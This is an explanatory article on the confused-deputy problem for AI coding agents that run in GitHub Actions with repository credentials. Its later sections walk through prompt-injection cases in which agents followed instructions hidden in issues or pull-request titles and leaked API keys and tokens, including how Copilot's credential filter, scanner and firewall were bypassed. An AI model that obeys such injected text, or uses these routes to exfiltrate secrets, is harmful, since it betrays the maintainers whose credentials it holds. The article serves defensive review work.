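# The confused-deputy problem for AI coding agents that run in CI with repository permissions

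## Confused deputies and AI agents in continuous integration

The confused-deputy problem is a security failure in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy, a systems architect, named the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler. It now also arises with AI coding agents, in which a large language model reads text, chooses a next step and carries it out with tools such as a file editor or a command shell. Software projects run these agents in continuous integration (CI), the automation that builds, tests and sorts incoming work whenever something changes in a code repository. The agent works with credentials from the repository's owner, but much of what it reads comes from people the owner doesn't know.

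In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a scanner over 13,392 automation files from 10,792 repositories and confirmed 496 cases in which an outsider's text could steer a privileged agent or the scripts that act on its output. The scanner finds only the patterns its rules describe, so it probably missed some cases in that sample.

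### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a story from the 1970s that he describes as nearly true, with inessential details changed. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Any user could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler's programmers also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had it write these to (SYSX)STAT, a file name they built into the code. To let the compiler write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own home directory, in this case SYSX.

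SYSX also held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing records. One user learned that name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. Because the compiler held the licence and BILL was in SYSX, the operating system opened it. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Nobody had broken an access rule. The user had no right to write to BILL, but he never tried to open it. He typed its name into a field that accepted file names, including those in other people's directories. The compiler's licence allowed it to open the file, and the operating system enforced that licence as its designers had defined it.

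Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each. The compiler cannot refuse every file outside the user's directory, because sending output elsewhere is useful. It cannot refuse SYSX, because that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some callers may have a legitimate reason to write there. A check for the name BILL would protect only one of several sensitive files, and the programmers would have to extend it whenever a new one appeared. He concludes that the code that wrote debugging output had been correct and became wrong when someone granted the licence, though nobody had edited it.

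Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority and no way to keep them apart. It wrote statistics under its own licence and was supposed to write debugging output under the user's permissions, but the operating system received both requests in the same form. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which authority to use, so that a request to write to the billing file, BILL, under the user's hat would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the system had other kinds of permission besides file access.

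Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) generalized the story in *Capability Myths Demolished*. A **confused deputy** is a program that is led to use its own authority for a party who lacks that authority. This is possible because of **ambient authority**, which is permission that applies to whatever a program does, without the program specifying on whose behalf it acts. Unix file permissions work this way. When a program asks to open a file, it presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under.

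The alternative is a **capability**, an unforgeable reference that names one object and carries the right to use it. The compiler would have held one capability for STAT, and the user would have supplied another for the debugging file. Typing "BILL" would have had no effect, because a name alone gives no access to a file. Miller and colleagues, who compare capabilities to keys, note that a program is still at risk of confusion if it tries every key it holds on every door.

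### How GitHub Actions runs an agent

GitHub, the largest host of public code, has its own CI service, GitHub Actions, whose terms recur below. An event is an activity in the repository, such as someone opening an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A workflow is automation that a maintainer defines in a repository file and that GitHub runs when a chosen event occurs. Each workflow contains one or more jobs, and each job runs on a runner, which is a machine, usually a virtual one. A job consists of steps, each of which either runs a shell script or calls an action, a reusable package of code. Steps in one job share the runner, so later steps can use whatever earlier steps leave on it. GitHub lists labelling new issues as a standard use for a workflow, a task that fixed scripts handled before agents.

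The first of two kinds of credential that can be present while a job runs is the workflow token, GITHUB_TOKEN, which GitHub creates at the start of each job. The token works only on the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. The maintainer sets its permissions in the workflow file. The token belongs to a GitHub App, a machine identity that GitHub installs on the repository when someone enables Actions. It therefore acts for that app, regardless of whose comment or issue started the run. As a safeguard, actions that a workflow performs with the token don't start further workflow runs, except through workflow_dispatch and repository_dispatch events.

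Every other credential is a secret, such as a model API key, a token for publishing packages or a cloud password. Maintainers store secrets in the repository's or organisation's settings, and the workflow file refers to them by name.

GitHub gives each workflow run a record of the event that triggered it, which can include text from outside, such as the title and body of an issue or the body of a comment. The maintainer can insert any of these fields into the workflow with an expression between `${{` and `}}`. In an agent's workflow, they usually go into the prompt, the text the model receives. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a labelling workflow simplified from OpenAI's codex repository, where the prompt begins with the maintainer's sentence asking for labels, followed directly by the issue's title and body. An agent may then read files, earlier comments, logs and code changes,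 all of which are added to the text the model receives.

### The example repository

Take a public repository with one maintainer, who has full rights over it. A stranger, meaning anyone else with a GitHub account, can read it, open issues and comment, and has no other rights. The maintainer has installed an agent for two purposes. It triages each new issue, which means labelling it and answering simple questions, and it does larger jobs when the maintainer summons it in a comment. The agent is Claude Code, which its developer Anthropic packages as an action. The workflow's relevant lines are these:

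```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
  issue_comment:
    types: [created]

permissions:
  contents: write
  issues: write
  pull-requests: write

jobs:
  triage:
    if: github.event_name == 'issues'
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
        with:
          allowed_non_write_users: "*"
          github_token: ${{ secrets.GITHUB_TOKEN }}
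          claude_args: '--allowedTools "Bash"'
          anthropic_api_key: ${{ secrets.ANTHROPIC_API_KEY }}
          prompt: |
            Label this new issue. Answer it if the docs do.
            Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
            Body: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}

  summon:
    if: github.event_name == 'issue_comment' && contains(github.event.comment.body, '@claude')
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
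    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
        with:
          github_token: ${{ secrets.GITHUB_TOKEN }}
          claude_args: '--allowedTools "Bash"'
          anthropic_api_key: ${{ secrets.ANTHROPIC_API_KEY }}
```

The `on` lines trigger the workflow when someone opens an issue or posts a comment, and a stranger can do either. The `permissions` lines set what the workflow token can do. `contents: write` covers the code, and the other two cover issues and pull requests. These lines are at the top of the file, so they apply to both jobs. Each `if` line limits its job to one kind of event, `runs-on` picks a GitHub-hosted Linux runner, and `actions/checkout` copies the repository onto it.

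The remaining lines configure the agent, as described in Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*. `anthropic_api_key` supplies the API key used to bill model usage, and `github_token` supplies the workflow token. By default, the action fetches a different token through Anthropic's GitHub App, but a maintainer who wants to let outsiders trigger the agent has to pass a token explicitly.

The `allowed_non_write_users` setting lets accounts without write access trigger the action. Ordinarily, the action checks whether the account that triggered an issue or pull request event has write access, which allows it to push changes, and the run fails if it does not. Setting the value to an asterisk removes that check for everyone. This is an understandable choice for triage, since most new issues on a public project come from strangers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's own example triage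 workflow shipped with the asterisk, although Anthropic's documentation flags the setting as risky.

The `claude_args` line gives the agent shell access by allowing the Bash tool. An agent with a plain-text prompt has no shell access until the maintainer adds such a line. The `prompt` block contains the maintainer's instruction, followed by whatever the stranger wrote.

The `summon` job has no `prompt` line, so the action waits for a comment that mentions `@claude` and treats that comment as the request. The job also has no asterisk, so the run fails if a stranger writes the comment but works if the maintainer does. But one of Anthropic's sample requests asks for a feature "based on the issue description", and on a public repository a stranger may have written that description.

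Hardy's case fits over this workflow quite closely:

| Tymshare | The example repository |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent, running in a job |
| The home files licence, good for all of SYSX | The workflow token, good for code, issues and pull requests |
| STAT, the reason for the licence | The new issue's labels and reply, the reason the triage job needs a token |
| BILL, which the licence happened to cover | The code, the pull requests and everyone else's issues |
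| The user who typed a file name | The stranger who wrote the issue |
| The field for debugging output | The title and body in the prompt |
| The operating system, which checked the licence | GitHub, which checks the token |

The model API key has no counterpart at Tymshare. It is a second authority on the same runner, over the maintainer's account with Anthropic.

The third and fourth rows matter most to anyone reviewing a setup. The triage job needs permission to write to issues, but it can also write code, only because the maintainer wanted that permission for the `summon` job and set it for the whole file. Similarly, Tymshare's programmers needed one writable file and granted access to a directory. A reviewer has to compare each job's permissions with its task, because reading the triage prompt would not reveal the mistake.

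The CI agent differs from Tymshare's compiler in two ways, and both make the agent's position worse. The compiler held the user's authority as well as its own licence, so switching between them was a workable fix. On GitHub, the runner never receives the stranger's authority. The workflow token belongs to the app, and the job has no credential limited to what the stranger is allowed to do. An outsider can also control more of what the agent does. The Tymshare user controlled only the name of the output file, and the compiler's code fixed everything else. An agent with a shell chooses both its operations and their targets based on text it reads, so an issue can influence which command runs, on what, and with what content.

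### Prompt injection and script injection

Writing about these workflows often conflates the confused deputy problem with **prompt injection**, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. Prompt injection is a way to steer the agent, while the confused deputy problem concerns whose authority the agent uses, and either can occur without the other. If the triage agent had no shell or token and could only print a suggested label in a log, a stranger's issue could still make it print nonsense. That would be prompt injection with almost no authority to misuse. A confused deputy can also occur in a workflow with no model, such as a script that closes whichever issue number a new issue names as its duplicate. A stranger could name any issue in the repository, and the script, like Hardy's compiler, would use its own authority to carry out the request, closing the issue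 with the workflow token.

**Script injection** happens when a workflow lets a shell parse untrusted text as code. It is older than coding agents and involves no model. GitHub's *Script injections* gives the example of a step that checks whether a pull request's title begins with a certain word. The script uses a `${{ }}` expression to insert the title between quotation marks. GitHub replaces the expression with the title before the shell starts, so a quotation mark in the title can close the string early, and the shell runs the rest as a command. An attacker can do the same with a branch name or an email address.

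Maintainers can reliably fix this by following GitHub's advice to put the untrusted value in an environment variable and have the script read the variable in the shell's own syntax. The shell then treats the title as a value instead of parsing it as part of the script. This does not protect the triage prompt. The `prompt` lines use the same `${{ }}` expressions, but their result goes to a model, which processes the text the same way however it arrived. Wang and colleagues distinguish syntactic control, where the attacker needs characters that an interpreter will parse, from semantic influence, where ordinary prose is enough. Both can occur in one workflow if a stranger steers the model and a script in a later job acts on the model's answer.

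David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have a fix as firm as the one for SQL injection. Developers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model cannot enforce that separation, because it only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. Training a model to favour its operator's instructions, or marking the untrusted part of the prompt, makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not create a boundary. He prefers to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and to concentrate on limiting what it can do. His argument depends on how current models work, and a different design could overturn it.

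In the example repository, the distinction determines which line to change. A filter that caught every hostile issue would stop strangers from steering the model, but the triage job would still have a token that can rewrite the code. Removing `contents: write` from that job would not make the model harder to steer, but a stranger who steered it could no longer use the job's token to change the code.

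## Who started the agent and who wrote what it reads

GitHub records one account as the one that started a workflow run, but a run that includes an agent usually involves more people. Someone wrote the workflow, someone triggered it, and any number of others may have written the issues, comments and code that the agent reads. The workflow token works the same way for all of them, so a reviewer has to find out who they are before deciding whether the token's permissions are acceptable.

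### Listing the parties to a run

Each job needs its own list, and so does each event that can start the job.

1. Find the workflow author. Establish which copy of the workflow file GitHub runs for this event and who can change that copy. For most events it is the one on the default branch (usually `main`), which only accounts with write access can change. For a pull request from a fork, which is another account's copy of the repository, it can be the stranger's own version.
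2. Find the triggering account. Work out which accounts can cause the event, either directly or by getting a bot or another workflow to cause it.
3. List the content authors. Start with the fields that the workflow puts into the prompt, then add everything the agent can fetch with its tools, such as the rest of the thread, other issues, repository files, build logs and web pages. Note who can write each one, and who can still change it after the run has started.
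4. Find the name on the output. The agent's token determines which account GitHub shows on its comments and commits, and whether those can start other workflows. If they can, make a list for those workflows too.

For the example repository, the result looks like this:

| | `triage` job | `summon` job |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow author | The maintainer | The maintainer |
| Triggering account | Anyone who opens an issue | The maintainer, since the action stops runs that strangers start |
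| Content authors in the thread | The account that opened the issue | The maintainer, the issue's author and everyone who has commented |
| Other content authors within reach | Anyone who has written in the repository's issues or pull requests, and the author of any web page | The same |
| Name on the output | `github-actions[bot]` | `github-actions[bot]` |

The `summon` job has the same token as the `triage` job but reads text from more people. A reviewer who checked only which account triggered `summon` would miss this and call the job safe.

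The token passed to the agent determines whose name appears on its comments. Both jobs pass the workflow token, so GitHub attributes the comments to its own Actions bot. Without the `github_token` line in the `summon` job, they would appear under Anthropic's app. If the maintainer supplied a personal access token, a credential tied to a person's account, they would appear under the maintainer's name, and nobody reading the thread could tell them from the maintainer's own comments.

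Other tokens lack the workflow token's safeguard against starting further runs. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* describes a workflow that uses a token the maintainer has stored as a secret to label new issues, and adding the label starts any workflow that runs on labelling. The example's triage agent uses the workflow token, so its labels don't start other workflows, but they would if the maintainer switched to the app's token. Pull requests are a partial exception. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, opening or updating a pull request with the workflow token does create runs, but they wait until someone with write access approves them.

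### What GitHub's identity fields record

A workflow can read several fields that identify people, and each is narrower than its name suggests.

`github.actor` is the account that started the run, and `github.triggering_actor` is the account that started the current attempt. They differ only when someone re-runs a workflow. If a stranger's issue starts the triage job and the maintainer re-runs it, the actor is still the stranger and the triggering actor is the maintainer. Re-runs once used the privileges of whoever requested them, but GitHub's *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* (2022) announced that they would use the original actor's privileges.

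Nobody triggers a scheduled run directly, so GitHub has to choose an actor for it. Someone who changes the repository's default branch becomes the actor for its scheduled workflows, as does someone with write access who reactivates a dormant schedule by changing its timing. GitHub says that removing a person from an organisation doesn't stop scheduled workflows that have that person as their actor, so a nightly agent run can be listed under the name of someone who left the project a year ago.

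The event's `sender` (`github.event.sender`) is the account whose action produced the event. It usually matches `github.actor`, but it can differ from the author of the text. For example, when a maintainer edits a stranger's comment, the sender is the maintainer, while the comment's `user` field still contains the stranger's account.

`author_association` describes how the author of an issue, comment or pull request relates to the repository. Its values include `OWNER`, `MEMBER`, `COLLABORATOR`, `CONTRIBUTOR` and `NONE`. These values don't specify permissions. `MEMBER` means that the author belongs to the organisation that owns the repository, which doesn't in itself give write access, and `CONTRIBUTOR` means only that the author has committed to the repository before. Each value applies to a single piece of text, so when someone comments on an issue, the event record has one value for the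 comment's author and another for the issue's author. In *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, the cloud-security company Wiz recommends checking the comment author's association for actions that have no caller check of their own. That test doesn't check who wrote the rest of the thread.

Names on code are even weaker evidence. Anyone who makes a Git commit can enter any author name. GitHub shows which account pushed the code, but that account may belong to neither the author nor the committer. If the push used a deploy key (an access key that belongs to a repository instead of a person), GitHub shows the administrator who verified the key.

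No field lists the accounts whose text the agent will read. GitHub couldn't fill in such a field when the run starts, because the agent decides during the run which comments, files and pages to open. No field records who originally wrote relayed text, either. If the maintainer pastes a stranger's error log into a comment, GitHub correctly records the maintainer as the comment's author, although the stranger wrote most of the words.

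### Which events a stranger can cause

GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* says that by default "every user with write access" can trigger workflows, which is easy to misread because other people can trigger them too. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) gives a more useful test, counting an event as untrusted when "someone other than a repository collaborator" can trigger it. It announced that workflows started by certain untrusted events could no longer write to a store of saved files that trusted workflows also use.

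The table applies to a public repository. "Both" means that the job can use the repository's secrets and can have a writable workflow token.

| Event | Who can cause it | Whose text arrives | Secrets and writable token for strangers and forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issues` (opened, edited) | Any account | The issue's author | Both |
| `issue_comment` | Any account that can comment on an issue or pull request | The commenter and the author of the issue or pull request | Both, including for comments on a fork's pull request |
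| `pull_request` | Any account, from a fork; a first-time contributor may need approval | The pull request's author, who also controls the code and the workflow file | Neither: no secrets, read-only token |
| `pull_request_target` | Any account, from a fork, with no approval step | The pull request's author; the fork's code too if the job fetches it | Both |
| `pull_request_review_comment` | Any account that can comment on the changed lines | The commenter and the pull request's author | Neither if the pull request comes from a fork |
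| `workflow_run` | Another workflow, which a stranger may have started | Whoever influenced the earlier run's files and logs | Both, even if the earlier run had neither |
| `schedule` | The clock, as the workflow author set it | Everyone whose text the agent fetches | Both; no fork is involved |
| Labelling (`labeled`) | Accounts with at least the triage role, and bots with a suitable token | The author of the labelled issue or pull request | Both under `issues` and `pull_request_target`; neither under `pull_request` from a fork |
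| Assignment (`assigned`) | The same as for labelling | The author of the assigned issue or pull request | The same as for labelling |
| Re-run | Accounts with write access | The authors in the original event record, and of anything the agent fetches now | The same as in the original run |

The triage role lets someone manage issues and pull requests without being able to push code, so even a label or an assignment can come from an account without write access. Starring or forking a repository, which any account can do, can also start a workflow. Those events carry almost no text, but an agent that runs on them still reads whatever it is prompted to read.

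A workflow's `permissions` lines determine whether its token has write access. A workflow without them gets the repository's default, and SonarSource, which makes code-analysis tools, warns that repositories and organisations created before 2023 may still have a broader default than the current read-only one.

Pull request events differ because GitHub gets the workflow file from different places. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that `pull_request`, `pull_request_review` and `pull_request_review_comment` run the file from the pull request's merge commit, a trial merge of the proposed change. When the change comes from a fork, a stranger controls that file, so GitHub withholds secrets and gives the job a read-only token.

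This makes two comment boxes on the same web page behave differently. If the maintainer calls the agent in the main conversation of a pull request from a fork, the event is `issue_comment`, and the job gets the model API key and the writable token. If the maintainer comments on a changed line, the event is `pull_request_review_comment`. A workflow triggered by that event would run without the API key, so the agent could not call its model.

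Wiz lists `pull_request_review_comment` among the events that give outsiders' runs access to secrets. GitHub's documentation contradicts this for pull requests from forks, but the restriction depends on where the pull request comes from, not on who comments. A stranger who comments on a line in a pull request from one of the repository's own branches should therefore still start a run with secrets, as Wiz's list implies. The list also omits `workflow_run`, which GitHub treats as untrusted when a fork's pull request started the chain of workflows.

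### Recent changes to pull_request_target

A `pull_request` run from a fork gets no API key, so a maintainer who wants an agent to review strangers' pull requests will probably use `pull_request_target`. That event gives the run the base repository's token and secrets. GitHub describes this as the same trust it gives to events that only collaborators can trigger. The run also starts without manual approval (The Hacker News, 2026).

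GitHub has changed the `pull_request_target` event twice in the past year. Since 8 December 2025, the event has always taken the workflow file from the default branch. Before that, it took the file from the branch the pull request proposed to merge into, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). A stranger could open a pull request against an old branch whose workflow still had a flaw that the maintainer had fixed on `main`, and attackers did exploit outdated workflows this way.

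The other change concerns what GitHub calls a "pwn request", in which a privileged workflow fetches and runs a fork's code. In June, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, which refuses to fetch a fork's pull request code under `pull_request_target`. It also refuses under `workflow_run` if a pull request event started the earlier workflow. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reported that by the end of July GitHub had extended this protection to workflows that name only a major version. The example's `actions/checkout@v6` therefore has it too. Workflows pinned to an exact version or commit need an update to get it, and version 1 gets no fix. Maintainers who need the old behaviour can set the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` input.

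These changes solve only part of the problem for an agent. They keep a stranger's code off the privileged runner, but the pull request's title and description are already in the event record, so they reach the prompt without a checkout. GitHub says the new version doesn't block code that a workflow fetches with other commands, or pwn requests that start from other events such as `issue_comment`. The example's `summon` job has both gaps. Its agent has a shell, so if the maintainer asks it to look at a fork's pull request, it can fetch the fork's code itself.

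A `workflow_run` job can be just as exposed without fetching any code. In an example from GitHub, an unprivileged workflow saves a pull request's number in a file, and a privileged one downloads the file and comments on that pull request. The privileged workflow first checks that the file contains a whole number, because a stranger can edit the unprivileged workflow to save anything. An agent that reads test logs to explain a failure can't run a similar check, because a stranger's code can write any text to the logs.

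### How the triggering account and the content author come apart

Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the same words can be harmless or hostile depending on who wrote them and whose agent reads them. A project that tells its own triage agent to skip an issue is configuring it, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking it. The identity fields would distinguish the two if the triggering account had written everything the agent read. In the example repository, that condition fails in at least five ways.

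The most common case is the one the maintainer intended. A stranger reports a crash and proposes a fix, and the maintainer comments "@claude please fix this", relying on the stranger's description of the fix. The actor, the triggering actor and the sender are all the maintainer, and the comment's association is `OWNER`. Only the issue's own association, `NONE`, shows that a stranger is involved, and the action's caller check doesn't use it.

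It can also happen in a thread that the maintainer opened. Suppose the maintainer writes an issue about plans for the next version, and a stranger adds a comment that doesn't mention `@claude`, so the `summon` job doesn't run. A week later, the maintainer summons the agent to start on the work. Every identity field in the event record now names the maintainer, who wrote both the issue and the new comment. The stranger's comment isn't in the record, and the agent gets it only when it fetches the thread. This case is harder to notice than the crash report, because a check on the issue's author would also pass.

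An issue's author can edit it at any time, including after the agent is triggered but before it reads the issue. The event record keeps the issue as it was when the event occurred, whereas a request to GitHub during the run returns the current version. A maintainer might read a stranger's reasonable request and summon the agent, and the stranger might then rewrite the request before the runner starts. Unless the action discards later edits, the agent works from text the maintainer never saw. The `triage` job's prompt comes from the event record, so later edits don't affect it unless the agent uses its shell to look at the issue again. Re-runs can make the two versions differ more, because they combine the old record with the current thread.

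Pull requests have the same weakness when a maintainer's label starts the agent. The event record identifies the commit that was current when the maintainer added the label. If the job checks out the latest code on the branch, it may get a commit that the stranger pushed after that.

A scheduled run can expose an agent to strangers' text even though it has no outside trigger. Suppose the maintainer adds a weekly job in which the agent summarizes open issues and closes those that seem out of date. The agent reads text from every stranger with an open issue, so anyone can reach it by posting one and waiting. `schedule` may expose an agent to more strangers at once than any other event. GitHub's cache rules still treat it as trusted, because they consider who can cause an event and not whose text the agent reads.

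A bot may act because a stranger asked it to. If an automation uses a stored token to label new issues, a stranger who opens an issue indirectly causes the labelling event, but GitHub records the account behind the token as the actor. Wiz found that outsiders could also make Dependabot, GitHub's dependency-update bot, appear as the actor by giving it commands in a comment. A name ending in `[bot]` doesn't show that the maintainer installed the bot, because apps from elsewhere can open issues on a public repository.

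The agent is one of these bots. When it answers a stranger's issue, its reply may repeat the stranger's words, and GitHub attributes the reply to `github-actions[bot]`. If the maintainer later summons the agent in that thread, it reads those words in a comment from the project's own bot. A reviewer who trusts comments by the project's bots needs to check what those bots had read.

### The Comment and Control disclosure

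In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published three attacks on agents from different vendors. A stranger could start two of them, but the third needed a maintainer's help. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported that Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted him. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026) reproduces his post. The attacks' name, Comment and Control, plays on "command and control", the term for the servers attackers use to direct hijacked machines. Here an attacker needs no such server, because both the instructions and the stolen credentials pass through GitHub.

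One attack targeted Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that examines pull requests for vulnerabilities. The action put the pull request's title directly in the prompt and started the agent without restricting its tools, in a process that had inherited the job's credentials. Guan opened a pull request whose title contained instructions. The agent followed them and listed the credentials, including the model API key and the workflow token, as if they were a security finding. The action then posted the result as a comment on the pull request. The credentials also appeared in the run's log, where maintainers are less likely to look.

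The rules in the event table limit who could do this. A pull request from a fork gets no secrets under `pull_request`, as OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* also notes. A stranger would have needed a repository that used `pull_request_target` or otherwise gave secrets to runs triggered from forks. Guan acknowledges the default but says some repositories use the riskier configuration.

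The attack on Google's Gemini CLI Action had no such limit, because it used an issue. The workflow put the issue's title, body and comments into the prompt. The attacker opened an issue and added comments that pressed the agent further, until it published its own API key in a public comment. Workflows triggered by issue events have access to secrets, and Wiz lists this action among those that don't check who triggers them. Unless the workflow author had added a check, any account could carry out the whole attack alone.

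GitHub's Copilot coding agent, by contrast, starts when someone assigns it an issue, and then it writes code and opens a pull request. A stranger could write the issue, but someone at the project had to assign it. Guan wrote an issue with a harmless visible request to debug something and put further instructions in an HTML comment. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, so the person who assigned the issue saw only the harmless request. Copilot received the raw text, including the comment. It followed the hidden instructions and opened a pull request that contained four encoded credentials.

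Copilot also had three protections that the other two agents lacked, but all three failed. A filter removed credentials from the agent's shell, but the shell could inspect other processes on the same machine that still held them. A scanner searched the agent's changes for known credential patterns before the push, but the encoding hid those patterns. A firewall limited where the agent could send data, but it had to allow GitHub, and the credentials left in an ordinary push.

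The Copilot attack matters most for the example's `summon` job. In the Gemini attack, the same stranger triggered the run and wrote the content, so a caller check would have stopped it. A caller check would have allowed the Copilot run, because the person who triggered it was trusted by the project to assign issues. More careful reading probably wouldn't have helped either, since the page where the maintainer made the decision didn't show the text that mattered.

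Guan's post, the main source for all this, shows that the attacks worked but not how often they would. The vendors' reactions support it. Strangers have also tried a similar attack on a live project. Nakibly and Babo, who found such attacks to be rare, describe a July 2026 issue in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI. It looked like an ordinary bug report, but a hidden comment contained instructions for the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy the workflow token to a place where a later step might publish it.

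All three vendors paid Guan a bounty. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and paid $100. It said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", expanded the security advice in its documentation, and blocked the command Guan had used to find the credentials. Guan objects that other commands can reach the same data, and that a list of permitted tools would be safer than a list of forbidden ones. Google accepted the Gemini report and paid $1,337.

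GitHub initially closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan responded with the filter's code, which he had recovered from the published program, to show that GitHub had meant to prevent this exposure. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" that it was looking for ways to restrict. The fixes that Anthropic and GitHub described address how an agent can access credentials after someone has steered it, but they still leave strangers' text in the prompt.

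## What the agent could be made to do

Once a reviewer knows whose text can reach the agent, they need to work out how much harm that text could do. The prompt is a poor guide to this because a stranger who steers the agent can use everything the job can reach, including things that don't appear in the workflow file. This is true even in the example, where the triage prompt covers only labels and an answer.

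### Listing the agent's authority

Take one job at a time and write down everything it can reach, even if its task doesn't call for it.

1. Read the token's permissions. Once the `permissions` lines name any permissions, the token gets none of those they leave out. If the maintainer passes the agent some other token, list what that one can do as well.
2. List the secrets. For each one, find out what the service that issued it will accept it for, because the name a maintainer gave it proves nothing. Some tools also pick up secrets by themselves. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature for describing an agent's job in Markdown, looks for a secret called `GH_AW_GITHUB_MCP_SERVER_TOKEN`. If the repository has one, the feature uses it for all its GitHub tools, even when the workflow never refers to it, according to GitHub's *Authentication (Projects)*.
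3. Look for credential files from earlier steps. By default, `actions/checkout` leaves the workflow token on the runner so that later Git commands can use it. Steps that log in to a cloud provider or a package registry often leave something similar. An agent with a shell can read these files even if nobody passed it the credentials.
4. List the tools, and for each one consider what it could do with inputs of a stranger's choosing. A shell counts as every program on the runner. So does any command that installs packages, because a package can contain scripts that run during installation.
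5. Find the ways out. Network connections and web tools are the obvious ones, but a stranger can also read comments, issue text, branches and run logs on a public repository.
6. Check access to other repositories. The workflow token can't read other private repositories, according to GitHub's *Token Reference*, but a personal access token or a GitHub App may be able to.
7. Check the cache, a store in which one run saves files, such as downloaded dependencies, for later runs to reuse. Find out which other workflows restore files from it and what credentials they hold.
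8. Follow the output. Find every later step, job or workflow that uses the agent's answer, files or commits, and list its authority too.

The list can get shorter over time. Agentic workflows used to need a stored personal access token, but GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced in June that they could run on the workflow token. A maintainer who set up a workflow before then may still have the old token in the repository's secrets, and it will work until it expires or someone revokes it.

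### How text becomes an action

Wang and colleagues describe two routes from a stranger's text to a change in the repository. In **Prompt-to-Agent**, the text reaches an agent's prompt and the agent acts on it with its own tools. In **Prompt-to-Script**, the text influences the agent's answer, and a later script acts on that answer. Their issue-labelling workflow, simplified from one in OpenAI's codex repository, includes both routes.

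That workflow has two jobs. Any account can start the first, `get-labels`, by opening an issue. This job gives the agent the issue's title and body and prompts it for a list of labels in JSON. If text in the issue causes the agent to run a command during this job, the attack is Prompt-to-Agent, and the damage depends on the tools and credentials in `get-labels`. The second job, `apply-labels`, contains no model. It extracts the labels from the agent's answer and adds them to the issue using GitHub's command-line program. If text in the issue only causes the agent to return different labels, the attack is Prompt-to-Script, and the damage depends on what `apply-labels` can do and how much of that the agent's answer controls.

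Here the model's answer controls very little. The script gets the issue number from the event record, so a stranger can mislabel only the issue they opened. Google's example triage workflow for its Gemini action gave the model more control, because the answer contained issue numbers as well as labels. Its script checked that the labels were valid, but not that each number belonged to an issue the model had been asked about. A stranger could therefore use one hostile issue to relabel any other issue or pull request. Google has since fixed the example, but Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows that had copied it or a close variant.

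GitHub's own template for summarizing new issues was worse, although its model had no tools and could only return text. A later step inserted the model's summary into a shell command with a `${{ }}` expression, which allowed script injection. A stranger who persuaded the model to write harmful characters could get the shell to run them with a token that could write to issues. A review of the model's tools alone would have missed this. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but the researchers' scan found 93 workflows that still used the old version.

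Wang and colleagues confirmed 496 cases, most of them Prompt-to-Script. The most common effect was a write to GitHub or a call to its API, which occurred in 391 cases. Shell or tool execution occurred in 307 and file changes in 81, and some cases had more than one of these effects. Only four involved sending data over the network, although a stranger who can run shell commands will often get network access too.

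### PromptPwnd and direct use of the token

In December 2025 the security company Aikido published a group of these flaws under the name PromptPwnd. Its main example was the triage workflow in Google's Gemini CLI repository, which passed strangers' issues unchecked to an agent that held credentials.

The workflow's author had put the issue's title and body in environment variables, the usual remedy for script injection, but this text still reached the prompt. Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that the agent had a model API key, a Google Cloud access token and a workflow token with write access. The workflow limited its shell to four commands, which printed text and viewed, edited or commented on issues.

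Aikido's test issue began with what looked like a complaint about a login button, followed by text styled as additional project instructions. The agent followed these instructions and used the edit command to write the API key and the workflow token into the body of the issue, which anyone could read on a public repository. Each command was reasonable to allow for triage, and the agent needed the API key to call its model, so a reviewer who assessed the tools and the secrets separately could have approved both.

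Aikido ran the test in a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so the test shows what the agent would do, but not that anyone stole from Google. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, also says the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but doesn't name them.

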